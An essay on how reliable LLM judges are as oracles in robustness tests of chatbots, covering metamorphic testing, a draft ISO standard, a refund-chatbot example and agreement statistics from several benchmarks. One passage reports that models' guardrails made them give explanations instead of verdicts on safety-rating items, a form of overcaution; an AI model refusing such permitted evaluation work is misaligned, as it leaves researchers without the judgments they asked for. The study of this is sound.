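# Language model judges as oracles in robustness tests of text generators: how reliable their verdicts are

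## Why a robustness test of a text generator needs a judge

Robustness testing means changing a system's input in a small way that should not matter and checking whether the system still behaves acceptably. A tester might add typing errors to a customer's question, reword it, or paste a web address at the end. The check is simplest when the system has a small, fixed set of possible outputs. A text generator, such as a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), is harder to test because it can answer one question acceptably in many different wordings. Testers therefore often use a second language model, called an LLM judge, to read the outputs and give a verdict. The test result can be no more reliable than the judge's verdicts.

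### The oracle problem, and how a classifier avoids it

Every software test needs a test oracle, something that decides whether an output passes or fails. The simplest oracle is a list of right answers. For a sentiment classifier, a program that sorts sentences into positive, neutral and negative, people can label some sentences by hand and count a failure wherever the program disagrees with the label. But failures of language models can be sparse and subtle, as Terragni (2026) argues in *From Untestable to Testable*, so testers often need millions of inputs to be confident in a model, and hiring people to label that many is usually impractical. When the right output is unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to establish, testers face what is called the oracle problem.

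Metamorphic testing, which T.Y. Chen and two colleagues proposed in 1998, avoids part of the problem. The tester runs the system on two or more related inputs and checks a relation between the outputs, without having to judge whether any single output is right. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write the system as a function f from inputs X to outputs Y, and define a metamorphic relation as a condition R ⊂ Xⁿ × Yⁿ that n inputs and their n outputs must jointly satisfy if the system is correct. Their example is a sentiment classifier that should give "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" the same label, so the relation is f(x₁) = f(x₂). If the labels differ, at least one is wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing the correct label.

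This works because there are only three labels, and a computer can check without error whether two of them are the same. The method still has two limits. A classifier that labels every sentence "positive" passes every test of this form, and the change to the input may accidentally alter its meaning, in which case the tester should want a different output. For a classifier, neither problem comes from comparing the two outputs.

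### How the draft ISO standard tests robustness

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have included this style of test in ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, a draft standard on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks (ISO, 2025). The draft is dated 8 December 2025. The enquiry vote among ISO's member bodies closed on 28 April 2026, and ISO's catalogue still listed the project as under development in June 2026, so the final wording may differ.

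ISO starts from the broad idea that a robust system maintains its level of performance under any circumstances, then describes several things a tester might expect of the output when the input changes. Under "Stability", the output must stay the same under a given perturbation, meaning a small change to the input. Under "Sensitivity", the output may change, but only within a certain neighbourhood, and the clause also covers variation in the model's confidence. The clause "Relevance" uses the word "acceptability", but about how strongly each part of an input influences the output, rather than whether a customer got an acceptable answer. A person then has to interpret that influence one input at a time.

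ISO lists this test under "Targeted assessment of the system's response to a perturbation". The tester perturbs a large set of inputs, runs the system, and calculates the percentage of test instances that fail. ISO illustrates this with CheckList, a method for testing language software published by Ribeiro and colleagues in 2020. To test robustness to typing errors, the tester swaps random characters with their neighbours and observes whether the output changes. To test robustness to clutter in social media posts, the tester adds random web addresses at the end and checks that the output stays the same. To test sensitivity, the tester adds a positive phrase to a text and checks that the classifier's confidence in "positive" rises, or at least does not fall by more than a set amount.

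Under "Thresholding process", the tester must set a threshold before the assessment, taking account of the task, the domain, the specific use and existing good practice. The system counts as robust on that property if its measured failure rate is below the threshold. ISO does not prescribe a specific threshold.

In the clause "General", which opens "Statistical measures of robust behaviour", ISO notes that metamorphic testing compares outputs with one another, so testers can use it without annotated data. This saves annotation work when testing a classifier, but only because the method of comparing two outputs does not itself need checking. No such method exists for free text.

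### Why the comparison fails for free text

A chatbot that receives the same question twice, with no typing errors, may well word its two answers differently. Zheng and colleagues point out that differences in hardware and implementation can cause this even when the model is set to always choose its most probable next piece of text. A strict stability test would count such a pair as a failure, although no perturbation caused the difference. It would probably fail nearly every pair of answers that are several sentences long.

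Sensitivity can allow for different wordings of one answer only if there is a measure of distance that places them close together. The clause doesn't define one, and it isn't obvious what it should be. "You can return these without a receipt" and "You cannot return these without a receipt" differ by three letters but mean opposite things. Software that compares meanings instead of letters can avoid this mistake, but someone has to choose a cutoff, and the software can still be wrong. Terragni used a similarity score computed by BERT, an earlier language model, and writes that the score "effectively becomes part of the oracle". When his group checked 937 reported violations by hand, only about 62% were real, partly because of this reliance on the score.

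ISO describes another method under "Robustness assessment based on performance drops". The tester measures performance on ordinary inputs and on perturbed ones, then compares the drop with a threshold. The two outputs no longer have to resemble each other, but each now needs a score, and scoring a free-text answer raises the oracle problem again. (For metrics on language tasks, ISO refers to a separate project, ISO/IEC AWI 23282.) Average performance can also hide answers that got worse. If typing errors turn ten good answers in a hundred into bad ones and, by luck, ten bad answers into good ones, the measured drop is zero.

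So both routes need a judge that can read text. A person could do this, but metamorphic testing was supposed to save that labor.

### What one can ask an LLM judge

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to give a verdict on another model's output. It rates one output alone in pointwise judging and compares two outputs in pairwise judging. In a robustness test, the two outputs are normally a test pair, which consists of the output for the original input and the output for its perturbed version.

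The tester also has to decide what to ask about the two outputs: whether they are equivalent (say the same thing), whether each is acceptable, or which is better. These questions are easy to confuse, but they are not interchangeable.

Suppose an invented shop has a chatbot that answers questions about refunds. The shop refunds purchases within 30 days, to the card the customer used, if the customer shows either the receipt or the order confirmation email. The original question is "Can I get a refund on shoes I bought two weeks ago if I lost the receipt?" The perturbed version swaps neighbouring letters in three words, which become "refnud", "sheos" and "reciept". The chatbot replies to the original question, "Yes. You have 30 days to return them, and your order confirmation email can stand in for the receipt." It replies to the misspelt one, "Yes, as long as you can show the order confirmation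 email. We'll refund the card you paid with."

A comparison of strings reports a failure. A tester who uses an LLM judge would instead send it the policy, both versions of the question and both answers, with an instruction along these lines:

> Using only the policy above, decide for each answer whether it is correct and settles the customer's question. Then state whether the two answers are equally acceptable. Reply YES or NO, with one sentence of explanation.

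A sensible verdict would be "YES. Both answers correctly tell the customer that a refund is possible and that the confirmation email replaces the receipt." This is an equal-acceptability verdict, which means that both outputs of a test pair meet the requirement equally well. An equivalence verdict means that the two outputs say the same thing, whether or not it is right. That verdict would be wrong here, because only one answer gives the deadline and only the other mentions the card.

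The judge's prompt should contain both versions of the question because an edit can change the right answer. If a customer bought the shoes 31 days ago and a random character swap turns "31" into "13", the right answer changes from no to yes. A judge that received only the original question would report a failure even though the chatbot had answered both versions correctly.

Here are four test pairs and what a careful reader would reply to each question. The shop and the original answer stay the same except where noted.

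| Test pair | Equivalent? | Each acceptable? | Which is better? | Did the typing errors do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two answers above | No | Both are | Debatable | No |
| Both answers promise a refund for 60 days | Yes | Neither is | Neither | No, but the chatbot is wrong about the policy |
| The original answer, and "Yes, your confirmation email is enough." | No | Both are | The original, which adds the deadline | No |
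| The original answer, and "No, we need the receipt." | No | Only the original is | The original | Yes |

The number of failures found in the same chatbot depends on what the tester counts as a failure. A tester who counts every pair that is not equivalent finds three failures out of four. A tester who counts every pair in which the original answer wins finds two, or three if the judge happens to prefer the original in the top row. A tester who asks whether each answer is acceptable, and counts only pairs in which the original passes and the perturbed version does not, finds one.

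If the prompt asks which answer is better and does not allow a tie, the judge must pick a winner even when the answers are equally good. If it picks at random, the original answer wins half the time, so a chatbot with no defect shows a failure rate of about 50%.

For most text generators, then, the question about acceptability is closest to what the tester wants to know. But a bank may want every customer who asks about a fee to receive the same information. A tester would then ask whether the answers are equivalent and separately check that the information is correct. What counts as "equally" acceptable also depends on the requirement. If an answer only has to be correct and usable, both answers in the third row of the table pass, even if a reader prefers the fuller one. If the shop requires every answer to state the deadline, the shorter answer fails.

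### Where the judge enters the failure rate

Suppose that a tester has n test pairs. For pair i, let hᵢ be 1 if the perturbation turned an acceptable answer into an unacceptable one, and 0 otherwise. The failure rate that the tester wants to know is

F = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n.

For a sentiment classifier under a stability test, a computer can fill in the corresponding values by checking whether two labels match. For a text generator nobody has the values of hᵢ. The tester has the judge's verdicts instead, jᵢ, with 1 for a reported failure, and computes

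F_judge = (j₁ + j₂ + … + jₙ) / n.

It is F_judge that the tester then compares with the threshold under ISO's pass rule.

The two rates can differ because the judge can err in two directions. A false alarm is a reported failure that is not there, as when the judge fails the pair in the top row of the table because only one answer mentions the deadline. A missed failure is a real failure that the judge passes, as when it accepts "No, we need the receipt" because the reply is polite and on topic. In safety tests the failure is a harmful output, so a missed failure there is a harmful output that the judge lets through. If a is the number of false alarms and m the number of missed failures, then

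F_judge = F + (a − m) / n.

A judge that is usually correct can still fail a chatbot that should pass. Suppose there are 1,000 test pairs, the typing errors do real harm in 50 of them, and the tester has set the failure threshold at 8% beforehand. The true failure rate is 5%, so the chatbot should pass. The judge misses 10 of the 50 real failures and raises false alarms on 57 of the other 950 pairs, or 6%. It therefore reports 97 failures, a rate of 9.7%, and the chatbot does not pass. The judge's verdict is correct on 933 of the 1,000 pairs, but its errors nearly double the reported failure rate. Real failures are rare, so even a small error rate on the many sound pairs produces more false alarms than there are real failures.

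The judge can also report too few failures. If 120 of the 1,000 pairs are real failures, and the judge misses 48 of them and raises 4 false alarms, it reports 76 failures, or 7.6%. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 12% then passes. If a and m are equal and above zero, the overall rate is right, but the list of failures that the developers receive is partly wrong.

Working out any of this for a real judge requires an independent source for hᵢ. In practice, people give their own verdicts on a sample of the same pairs, and these serve as the reference labels for checking the judge. But Terragni warns that human labellers may not agree on what "correct" looks like for open-ended outputs.

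A text generator can also give different answers to the same input, so a bad answer to the misspelt question may be due to chance rather than the spelling. A tester can roughly estimate how often this happens by running the unperturbed question twice and putting that pair of answers through the same procedure. Any failures are either ordinary variation in the chatbot or false alarms from the judge, and the tester needs the reference labels to tell them apart.

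## How often judges agree with human raters

Researchers usually compare an LLM judge's verdicts with reference labels on a fixed set of answers and report the agreement rate, which is the share of items on which the two match. *GuessArena* (2025), a benchmark that tests models' specialist knowledge with a guessing game, includes a typical study. On 1,200 randomly sampled items, the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the human labels 92.33% of the time. *GuessArena* concludes that GPT-4o is a reliable judge for the benchmark's purposes.

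It's hard to tell whether 92% agreement is good without knowing how easy the items were, how often two people would have agreed, and how many labels there were to choose from. The number of labels alone can change the figure a lot. In *KoAGE* (2026), a test of how well models understand newly coined Korean words, the LLM judge agreed with a human on 81.3% of 150 judgments when there were three grades. Merging the grades into "exact" and "not exact" raised agreement to 89.3% on the same verdicts, because disagreements between the other two grades no longer counted.

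### MT-Bench and the "over 80%" figure

The best-known agreement figure comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics. Six chatbots answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. They cast about 3,000 votes, each for the better answer or a tie.

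GPT-4 compared the same answers. Its choice sometimes depended on which answer came first, so the researchers ran each comparison twice, once in each order. They counted a win only if the same answer won both times and treated contradictory verdicts as ties.

They reported that GPT-4 agreed with humans more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. That is true only if one leaves out the ties. These are their figures for the answers to the first questions:

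| Who is compared | Ties left out | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human | 85% | 66% |
| Two humans | 81% | 63% |
| Two raters choosing at random | 50% | 33% |

The figures for the follow-up questions are almost the same, except that when ties are included, two humans agreed slightly more often (67%) than GPT-4 and a human did (66%).

Leaving out ties removes a lot of data. The 66% rests on 1,343 votes and the 85% on 859, so in the other 484 GPT-4, the human or both had called a tie. If the two rates are simple shares of those votes, GPT-4 and the human both called a tie in only about 155 of the 484, or roughly a third. (The same calculation for two humans gives 27% on the first questions and 36% on the follow-ups, so people were not clearly better at this.)

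This matters for robustness testing because a tie is the closest MT-Bench verdict to "equally acceptable". The two differ slightly, since two equally bad answers also tie, and a reader may prefer one of two acceptable answers. But if a chatbot handles typing errors well, most test pairs should come out equal. In the shop example above, the typing errors did no harm in 950 of 1,000 pairs. A tester therefore mainly needs the judge to be right about ties, which the 85% figure leaves out.

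The ties in MT-Bench are also a poor sample of that verdict, because the human labellers had instructions to use the tie button "sparsely" and some of GPT-4's ties are contradictions between its two runs.

Agreement also depends on how different the two answers are. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues calculated agreement separately for each pair of chatbots, again excluding ties. It was about 70% when the two chatbots won about equally often and nearly 100% when one was much better. Both outputs in a test pair come from the same chatbot, so I expect the lower end of that range to be more relevant.

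### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that subtracts what two raters would reach by chance. If p_o is the observed agreement rate and p_e the rate expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that. Suppose a judge agrees with humans 85% of the time and the two labels are equally common, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

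Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. In the shop chatbot example, 50 of 1,000 pairs were real failures and the judge reported 97, so 95% of pairs pass under the reference labels and 90.3% pass under the judge's. If the two sets of labels were independent, both would be "pass" for 0.95 × 0.903 = 85.8% of pairs and both would be "fail" for 0.05 × 0.097 = 0.5%, so p_e is 86.3%. The judge's actual agreement was 93.3%, which gives a kappa of 0.51.

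A judge that passed every pair without reading it would have a higher agreement rate, 95%, but its kappa would be zero. This is the main reason to report kappa in a robustness test, where real failures are usually rare.

When nearly all items have the same label, a handful of disagreements can pull kappa close to zero. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators checked whether models' legal arguments contained each of the required steps. They agreed on 97% of items, but kappa was only 0.14 because almost every step was present. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), another legal study, calls kappa unstable and uninformative on its own in this situation.

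Kappa also doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed failures. The second judge in the shop example missed 48 of 120 real failures and let a bad chatbot pass, but its kappa is 0.71, much higher than the kappa of the judge that raised too many false alarms.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran the largest comparison of this kind in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments, including repeated runs and runs with the answers swapped. Those runs showed that position bias varied greatly between judges and that length had almost no effect.

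The study used three existing benchmarks. MT-Bench contains human preferences. JudgeBench contains pairs of answers, one of them objectively correct, in subjects such as mathematics and coding. RewardBench pairs a "chosen" answer with a "rejected" one.

| Benchmark | Comparisons | Agreement rate, lowest to highest judge | Kappa, lowest to highest judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | 79% to 85% | 0.376 to 0.511 |
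| JudgeBench | 350 | 65% to 96% | 0.271 to 0.875 |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | 83% to 96% | 0.616 to 0.898 |

Kappa can also fail because of how the data are arranged, as RewardBench shows. The standard version always puts the chosen answer first, so the human label is always "first". A judge's observed agreement and chance agreement therefore both equal the share of times it picks the first answer, which makes kappa zero for every judge. Norman and colleagues had predicted kappas below 0.05 for this reason. After they randomised the order, RewardBench had the highest kappas of the three benchmarks.

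A judge that did well on one benchmark often did badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranked 17th on MT-Bench and 5th on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked in the top four on all three benchmarks.

Some of these changes in rank are probably noise. On MT-Bench, neighbouring judges in the ranking differ in kappa by less than 0.01 on average. Norman and colleagues do not give confidence intervals, but I estimate that sampling error alone is about 0.03 in either direction. Llama's fall from 5th to 20th is too large to be noise, since its kappa on JudgeBench is 0.283 and the best judge's is 0.875.

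The benchmarks also show different amounts of progress. Three successive OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, had kappas of 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench, and 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench. Newer models seem to have become much better at telling which answer is correct, but hardly any better at predicting which answer graduate students preferred in 2023.

These results come from a single prompt template. Norman and colleagues also switched off or restricted step-by-step reasoning in the models that offer it, to keep conditions similar for all judges. A tester who lets the judge reason first may get different results.

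### Why the MT-Bench kappas are so low

Norman and colleagues emphasise that agreement and kappa differ by an average of 39 percentage points on MT-Bench. They write that a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the difference to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three labels (first answer, second answer, tie).

A kappa of 0.48 is inconsistent with 85% agreement if one third is expected by chance, since those figures give a kappa of 0.775. Chance agreement would have to be 71% to produce 0.48, which is implausible if the labels are even roughly balanced.

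I think most of the gap between the agreement rate and kappa comes from ties. Norman and colleagues say their agreement rate excludes items that humans labelled as ties, but they describe kappa as a comparison with the human label set and mention no such exclusion. So the two numbers probably cover different sets of items.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that humans and a judge compare 1,000 pairs as follows:

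| Human label | Judge: first | Judge: second | Judge: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 323 | 47 | 10 | 380 |
| Second | 47 | 323 | 10 | 380 |
| Tie | 110 | 110 | 20 | 240 |
| Total | 480 | 480 | 40 | 1,000 |

The judge agrees with human raters on 646 of the 760 pairs that they did not call ties (85%), and on 20 of the 240 that they did. Across all 1,000 pairs, it agrees on 666, or 66.6%. Chance agreement is 37.4%, so kappa is 0.47. This judge looks much like the ones that Norman and colleagues measured.

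Two checks on real data support the same conclusion. The first uses the 2023 figures, in which GPT-4 and humans agreed 66% of the time with ties included, compared with 33% for random raters. This gives a kappa of about 0.49, consistent with the 2026 results.

The second check uses the benchmarks with no ties in the reference labels. When two labels are equally common, the gap between agreement and kappa should equal the judge's error rate. The average judge is wrong 9% of the time on RewardBench, where the average gap is 10 points, and 21% of the time on JudgeBench, where it is 24 points. On MT-Bench, which includes ties, the average judge is wrong on 17% of non-tied items, but the gap is 39 points.

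This suggests that judges are reasonably good at picking the winner when people see one, and that much of the shortfall in agreement comes from cases where people see a tie. But one would need each judge's table of verdicts, like the invented one above, to be sure how often it recognises a tie. The low kappas are still just as worrying for a robustness tester.

### Whether a judge is as good as another human

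A kappa of 0.48 may be as much as anyone can expect from a judge, since two human labellers on MT-Bench agreed 63% to 67% of the time with ties included, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 to 0.51. When a labeller disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues showed the labeller GPT-4's explanation. Labellers called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

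Several recent studies support this case, and with higher kappas:

- *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared three judges with labels from five experts. Kappa was between 0.77 and 0.84 depending on the criterion, within the range that pairs of experts reached with each other.
- *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which looks for undesirable behaviour in chatbots, reports 86.7% agreement between judge and humans (kappa 0.71) and 88.9% between humans (0.76).
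- In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol graded factual answers in three categories and agreed with human annotators on 90% to 93%, with kappas of 0.82 to 0.88.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) concludes from earlier work that, in subjective domains, well-prompted judges agree with human raters at least as well as the raters agree with each other.

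When a judge agrees with human raters more often than they agree with each other, I find it less reassuring than it sounds, partly because the two rates often aren't directly comparable. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Comparing the judge with the majority vote favors the judge further, because a majority is less noisy than one person. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) found that judges agreed with the human majority more than humans agreed with each other, and warns against reading much into this for that reason.

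Zheng, Chiang and colleagues knew about the problem and also compared individual labellers with the majority. On the first questions, with ties included, labellers matched the majority 81% of the time and GPT-4 67%. Without ties, the figures were 90% and 85%. The labellers' own votes presumably count towards the majority, which would inflate their figures. Still, GPT-4 no longer looks equal to a human, and the difference is larger when ties are included.

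Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond correlation* that uncertain human labels can make a machine judge look as reliable as a human. If two people disagree about whether an answer passes, a third label must match one of them, even if it comes from a coin toss. On that item, the coin toss agrees with people at least as well as they agree with each other. The more such items a dataset contains, the better any judge looks compared with the human raters.

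To test this, they grouped items by how much the human labels agreed. One dataset was MNLI, in which five people decided whether one sentence follows from another. They used Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa. Over all items, alpha was 0.70 among the humans and 0.72 between the judge and the human majority. On the 16% of items where people disagreed most, it was 0.04 among the humans and 0.37 for the judge. On the 58% where all five agreed, it was 1.00 among the humans and 0.83 for the judge.

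The last comparison is a little unfair to the judge, since humans score 1.00 on those items by definition and a sixth person would also have made some mistakes. But the judge mislabeled 11% of the unanimous items, and 20% in SNLI, a similar dataset. Ambiguity can't easily explain these errors. The same analysis of MT-Bench had only 11 to 26 unanimous comparisons for each pair of chatbots and gave mixed results, so I wouldn't rely on it.

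Elangovan and colleagues also point out that chance-corrected measures assume random errors like those people make, whereas a model's errors are systematic. In the drug discovery study, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with the human majority on the completeness of seven of 30 answers, and was stricter every time. Errors that all go in the same direction do not cancel out in a failure rate, even when kappa is high.

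There is some evidence that judges share these tendencies. *NormasTCU* (2026) asked people and LLMs to rate how relevant Brazilian legal documents were to search queries. Kappa was 0.55 to 0.73 between humans, 0.63 to 0.91 between LLMs (including pairs in which the same model had two different prompts), and mostly 0.41 to 0.60 between an LLM and a human. In this study, an LLM judge was therefore not interchangeable with another human rater.

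### How much depends on the task

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) introduced JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-labelled items, and tested 11 models on it. All judgments were pointwise.

GPT-4o's kappa averaged 0.28 on the datasets with categorical labels but varied widely among them. It was 0.84 on ordinary instruction-following tasks and 0.58 on an adversarial version of them. On factual consistency of summaries, it was 0.72, while individual humans scored 0.74 against their own combined label. On everyday conversations, it averaged 0.05 across the two properties that people rated, compared with 0.58 for humans.

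 The replies in question come from a dataset called Topical Chat.

Safety was the weakest area. GPT-4o's kappa was between −0.20 and −0.24 on DICES, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, and 0.01 on medical safety. Bavaresco and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' guardrails, since many models gave explanations instead of verdicts on such items. Human raters also often disagreed on DICES, scoring only about 0.3 against their combined label.

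On graded ratings, every model agreed better with non-experts than with experts. Every model also agreed better with people about human-written text than about machine-generated text, which is the only kind judged in a robustness test of a text generator. Asking the judge to reason step by step did not reliably help. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact kappas are out of date, but 2026 results from JudgeBench and MT-Bench show that large differences between tasks remain.

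In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as judges on 5,003 items from seven benchmarks (*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, 2026). Each item pairs an answer with one criterion. On yes-or-no criteria, the judges agreed with the human label for 76% to 79% of chemistry items and 70% to 80% of health advice items.

Six sets of items with graded criteria allowed a comparison between the judges and individual human raters. On four of them, all three judges agreed with the labels less than the human raters did. The largest gap was on essays by language learners, where the judges chose the same grade as the label 14% to 30% of the time, compared with 51% for human raters. On long answers to everyday questions, all three judges did better than the human raters. Part of the judges' shortfall may come from unwritten grading conventions,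 because the judges worked from rewritten criteria and the raters had the original instructions.

Rao and Callison-Burch also tested programs that predict ratings without reading the answer. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot replies, such a program matched 60% of the human labels, while the three LLM judges matched 39% to 55%. On every graded set, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The paper's main conclusions did not change when they repeated the test with each company's more expensive model.

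The highest kappas in these studies come from tasks where the judge checks an answer against something definite, such as a known fact or a correct solution. Deciding whether a refund answer fits a written policy is more like those tasks than like choosing the nicer of two essays, so there is some reason to be optimistic about asking a judge whether each answer is acceptable. Bavaresco and colleagues still recommend checking a judge against human labels for the particular task before using it, and their results vary enough that skipping this step is hard to justify.

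## How well judges recognise that two answers are equally acceptable

Few published studies directly measure how well judges recognise that two answers are equally acceptable. In the closest studies, judges either decide whether differently worded answers mean the same thing or can call a tie when neither answer is better. The results are mixed and depend heavily on the judge's instructions.

### Whether two answers mean the same

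*How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) used one of two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 as a judge to group a model's answers by meaning. The judge scored lists of five answers by how the answers grouped. Two experts scored 100 of the lists and settled their differences by discussion. The judge matched the experts' score exactly on 66% of the lists and came within one point on 91%. The paper calls the judge "a robust proxy for human semantic grouping" and cites a weighted kappa of 0.79, but this measure gives partial credit for near misses, which doesn't help a tester who needs a yes or no for each test pair. However, the judge's task of sorting five answers is harder than comparing two.

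GPT-5 did not do much better in *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026), where it checked semantic consistency during test set construction. People agreed with 21 of the 30 verdicts they checked. Half of those verdicts were acceptances, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.40. With only 30 items, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 83%.

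Judges seem to do better when they have a correct answer to compare with. The judges for *SciEGQA* (2025), a set of questions about scientific documents, were told to accept answers equivalent to the reference and reject any that contradicted it or omitted required information. Their majority vote matched human reviewers on 184 of 200 answers, with a kappa of 0.80.

*Inside-Out* (2025) reports more than 99% accuracy for a judge of short factual answers, but most of those cases were easy. For one type of fact, the judge rejected 311,324 of 314,880 candidate answers, and rejecting all of them would also have been right about 99% of the time. In a small but more informative check, annotators reviewed 135 answers that the judge had accepted even though the wording differed from the reference, and found 129 correct.

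The direction of a judge's errors matters as much to a failure rate as their number. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) had people check 100 verdicts from each of three judges on maths answers, and another 100 from one of those judges on factual questions. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge with two human raters on answers to legal questions that each had an official answer. The multi-table study also audited a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 57 answers.

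| Task and judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, Gemma-2-27b | 4% | 1% |
| Maths, Gemma-2-27b | 15% | 0% |
| Maths, GPT-4o | 0% | 10% |
| Maths, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4% | 0% |
| Legal questions | 0.9% | 10.8% |
| Questions about tables, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1 of 57 | 8 of 57 |

The legal figures are shares of all the answers. The last row follows the paper's description of its judge as conservative. The paper calls its percentages precision, but they fit a conservative judge only if they are shares of the answers that people labelled right or wrong. If they are precision, the judge was instead too lenient and accepted eight wrong answers.

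Every error in judging maths answers involved units. Gemma was too lenient about them and GPT-4o too strict, so switching judges would have reversed the direction of the error. The model judging legal answers tended to reject those that were consistent with the official answer but less specific, which human raters accepted. The shop chatbot's short reply, "Yes, your confirmation email is enough", is an example of such an answer. A prompt that lists what an answer must contain, including units and conditions, would at least specify which differences matter.

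These error rates are for single answers, but each test pair contains two. *Beyond Case Law*'s raters called 72% of the answers correct, so the judge wrongly rejected 10.8 / 72, or 15%, of the correct ones. Suppose a tester used this judge on pairs in which both answers are correct, and counted a failure when the judge accepted the original and rejected the perturbed version. If the judge's errors on the two answers were independent, it would raise a false alarm on 0.85 × 0.15 = 12.75% of these pairs. Errors on two similar answers probably often coincide, which would lower the false alarm rate because the test counts no failure when the judge rejects both. But the judge would also miss some real failures by wrongly rejecting the original answer.

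### What LLMORPH's false alarms came from

Metamorphic testing provides evidence from actual test pairs, although the largest study used a simpler comparison than an LLM judge. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) is the source of the finding above that about 62% of reported violations were real. The researchers built a program, LLMORPH, and ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The tests covered 36 metamorphic relations, such as "paraphrasing the input should not change the answer", across four tasks.

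Where a task had fixed labels, LLMORPH compared the labels directly. For free text, it used a small BERT-based model to convert the two outputs into vectors and measured their similarity. A score above 0.8 counted as equivalent. Where a relation required the outputs to differ, the score had to be below 0.4. Cho and colleagues chose these thresholds on trial data to keep 75% of the real failures, accepting the loss of the rest in exchange for fewer false alarms.

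LLMORPH reported a failure in 18% of tests. The three researchers inspected 967 of these failures by hand, taking three from almost every combination of model, task and relation, and judged 38% to be false alarms. (The paper's introduction gives 937, but three from every combination would come to 972, so 967 is probably right.) *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), a later description of the tool, puts the share of false alarms between 0% and 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

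Multiplying 18% by 62% does not give a corrected failure rate, because the researchers took the same number of failures from each combination. Relations that produced thousands of reports therefore count no more in the 62% than relations that produced a few.

The most common cause of false alarms was the edit to the input. For example, a program that added spelling errors turned "capital" into "apitpul", and it isn't clear that a chatbot should still understand the question. Replacing the similarity score with an LLM judge would fix this only if the judge was given both versions of the question and could detect when the edit was too severe.

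An LLM judge might help more with the remaining false alarms. On questions about a passage, 31% of the false alarms arose because the similarity score did not match "unknown" with another way of saying that the passage gave no answer. On a task that asked how two people or things were related, 24% arose because both answers were right. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, but "son" and "successor" are not similar enough to pass. A judge that only checked for equivalence would also fail this pair, so the tester would have to ask it whether each answer is acceptable.

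An equivalence check can also wrongly pass a pair. In about 27% of LLMORPH's tests, the original output was wrong according to the dataset's label but the relation still held, often because the model made a similar mistake both times. The shop chatbot that promises a 60-day refund twice is a similar case.

Repeating the test did not separate real failures from false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failing tests nine more times. Of the failures they had judged real, 21% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad edit to the input, since every rerun used the same edited input. The false alarms over "unknown" recurred much less often, and none appeared in all ten runs.

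### How readily judges call a tie

People call ties fairly often when they have the option. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), the median tie rate was 21.1% when those who chose a winner were almost evenly split, and it fell as one side became clearly better. *BayesJudge* (2026) converted existing ratings of summaries into pairwise verdicts and found a tie rate of 14.7%, with little difference between experts (15.9%) and crowd workers (13.9%). These comparisons mostly involve different systems, so pairs in a robustness test, which come from the same system, should tie more often.

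Whether an LLM judge calls more or fewer ties than people depends heavily on the judging format. When a judge rates each answer alone, ties are common because many answers get the same score. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found frequent ties in 12 judge models, whose ratings bunched near the top of the scale. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), 67% of pairs tied when answers were rated alone. The researchers had the judge directly compare the answers in 3,662 of the tied pairs where their reference standard favoured one answer. The judge named a winner 97.9% of the time and was right on 78.5% of the pairs.

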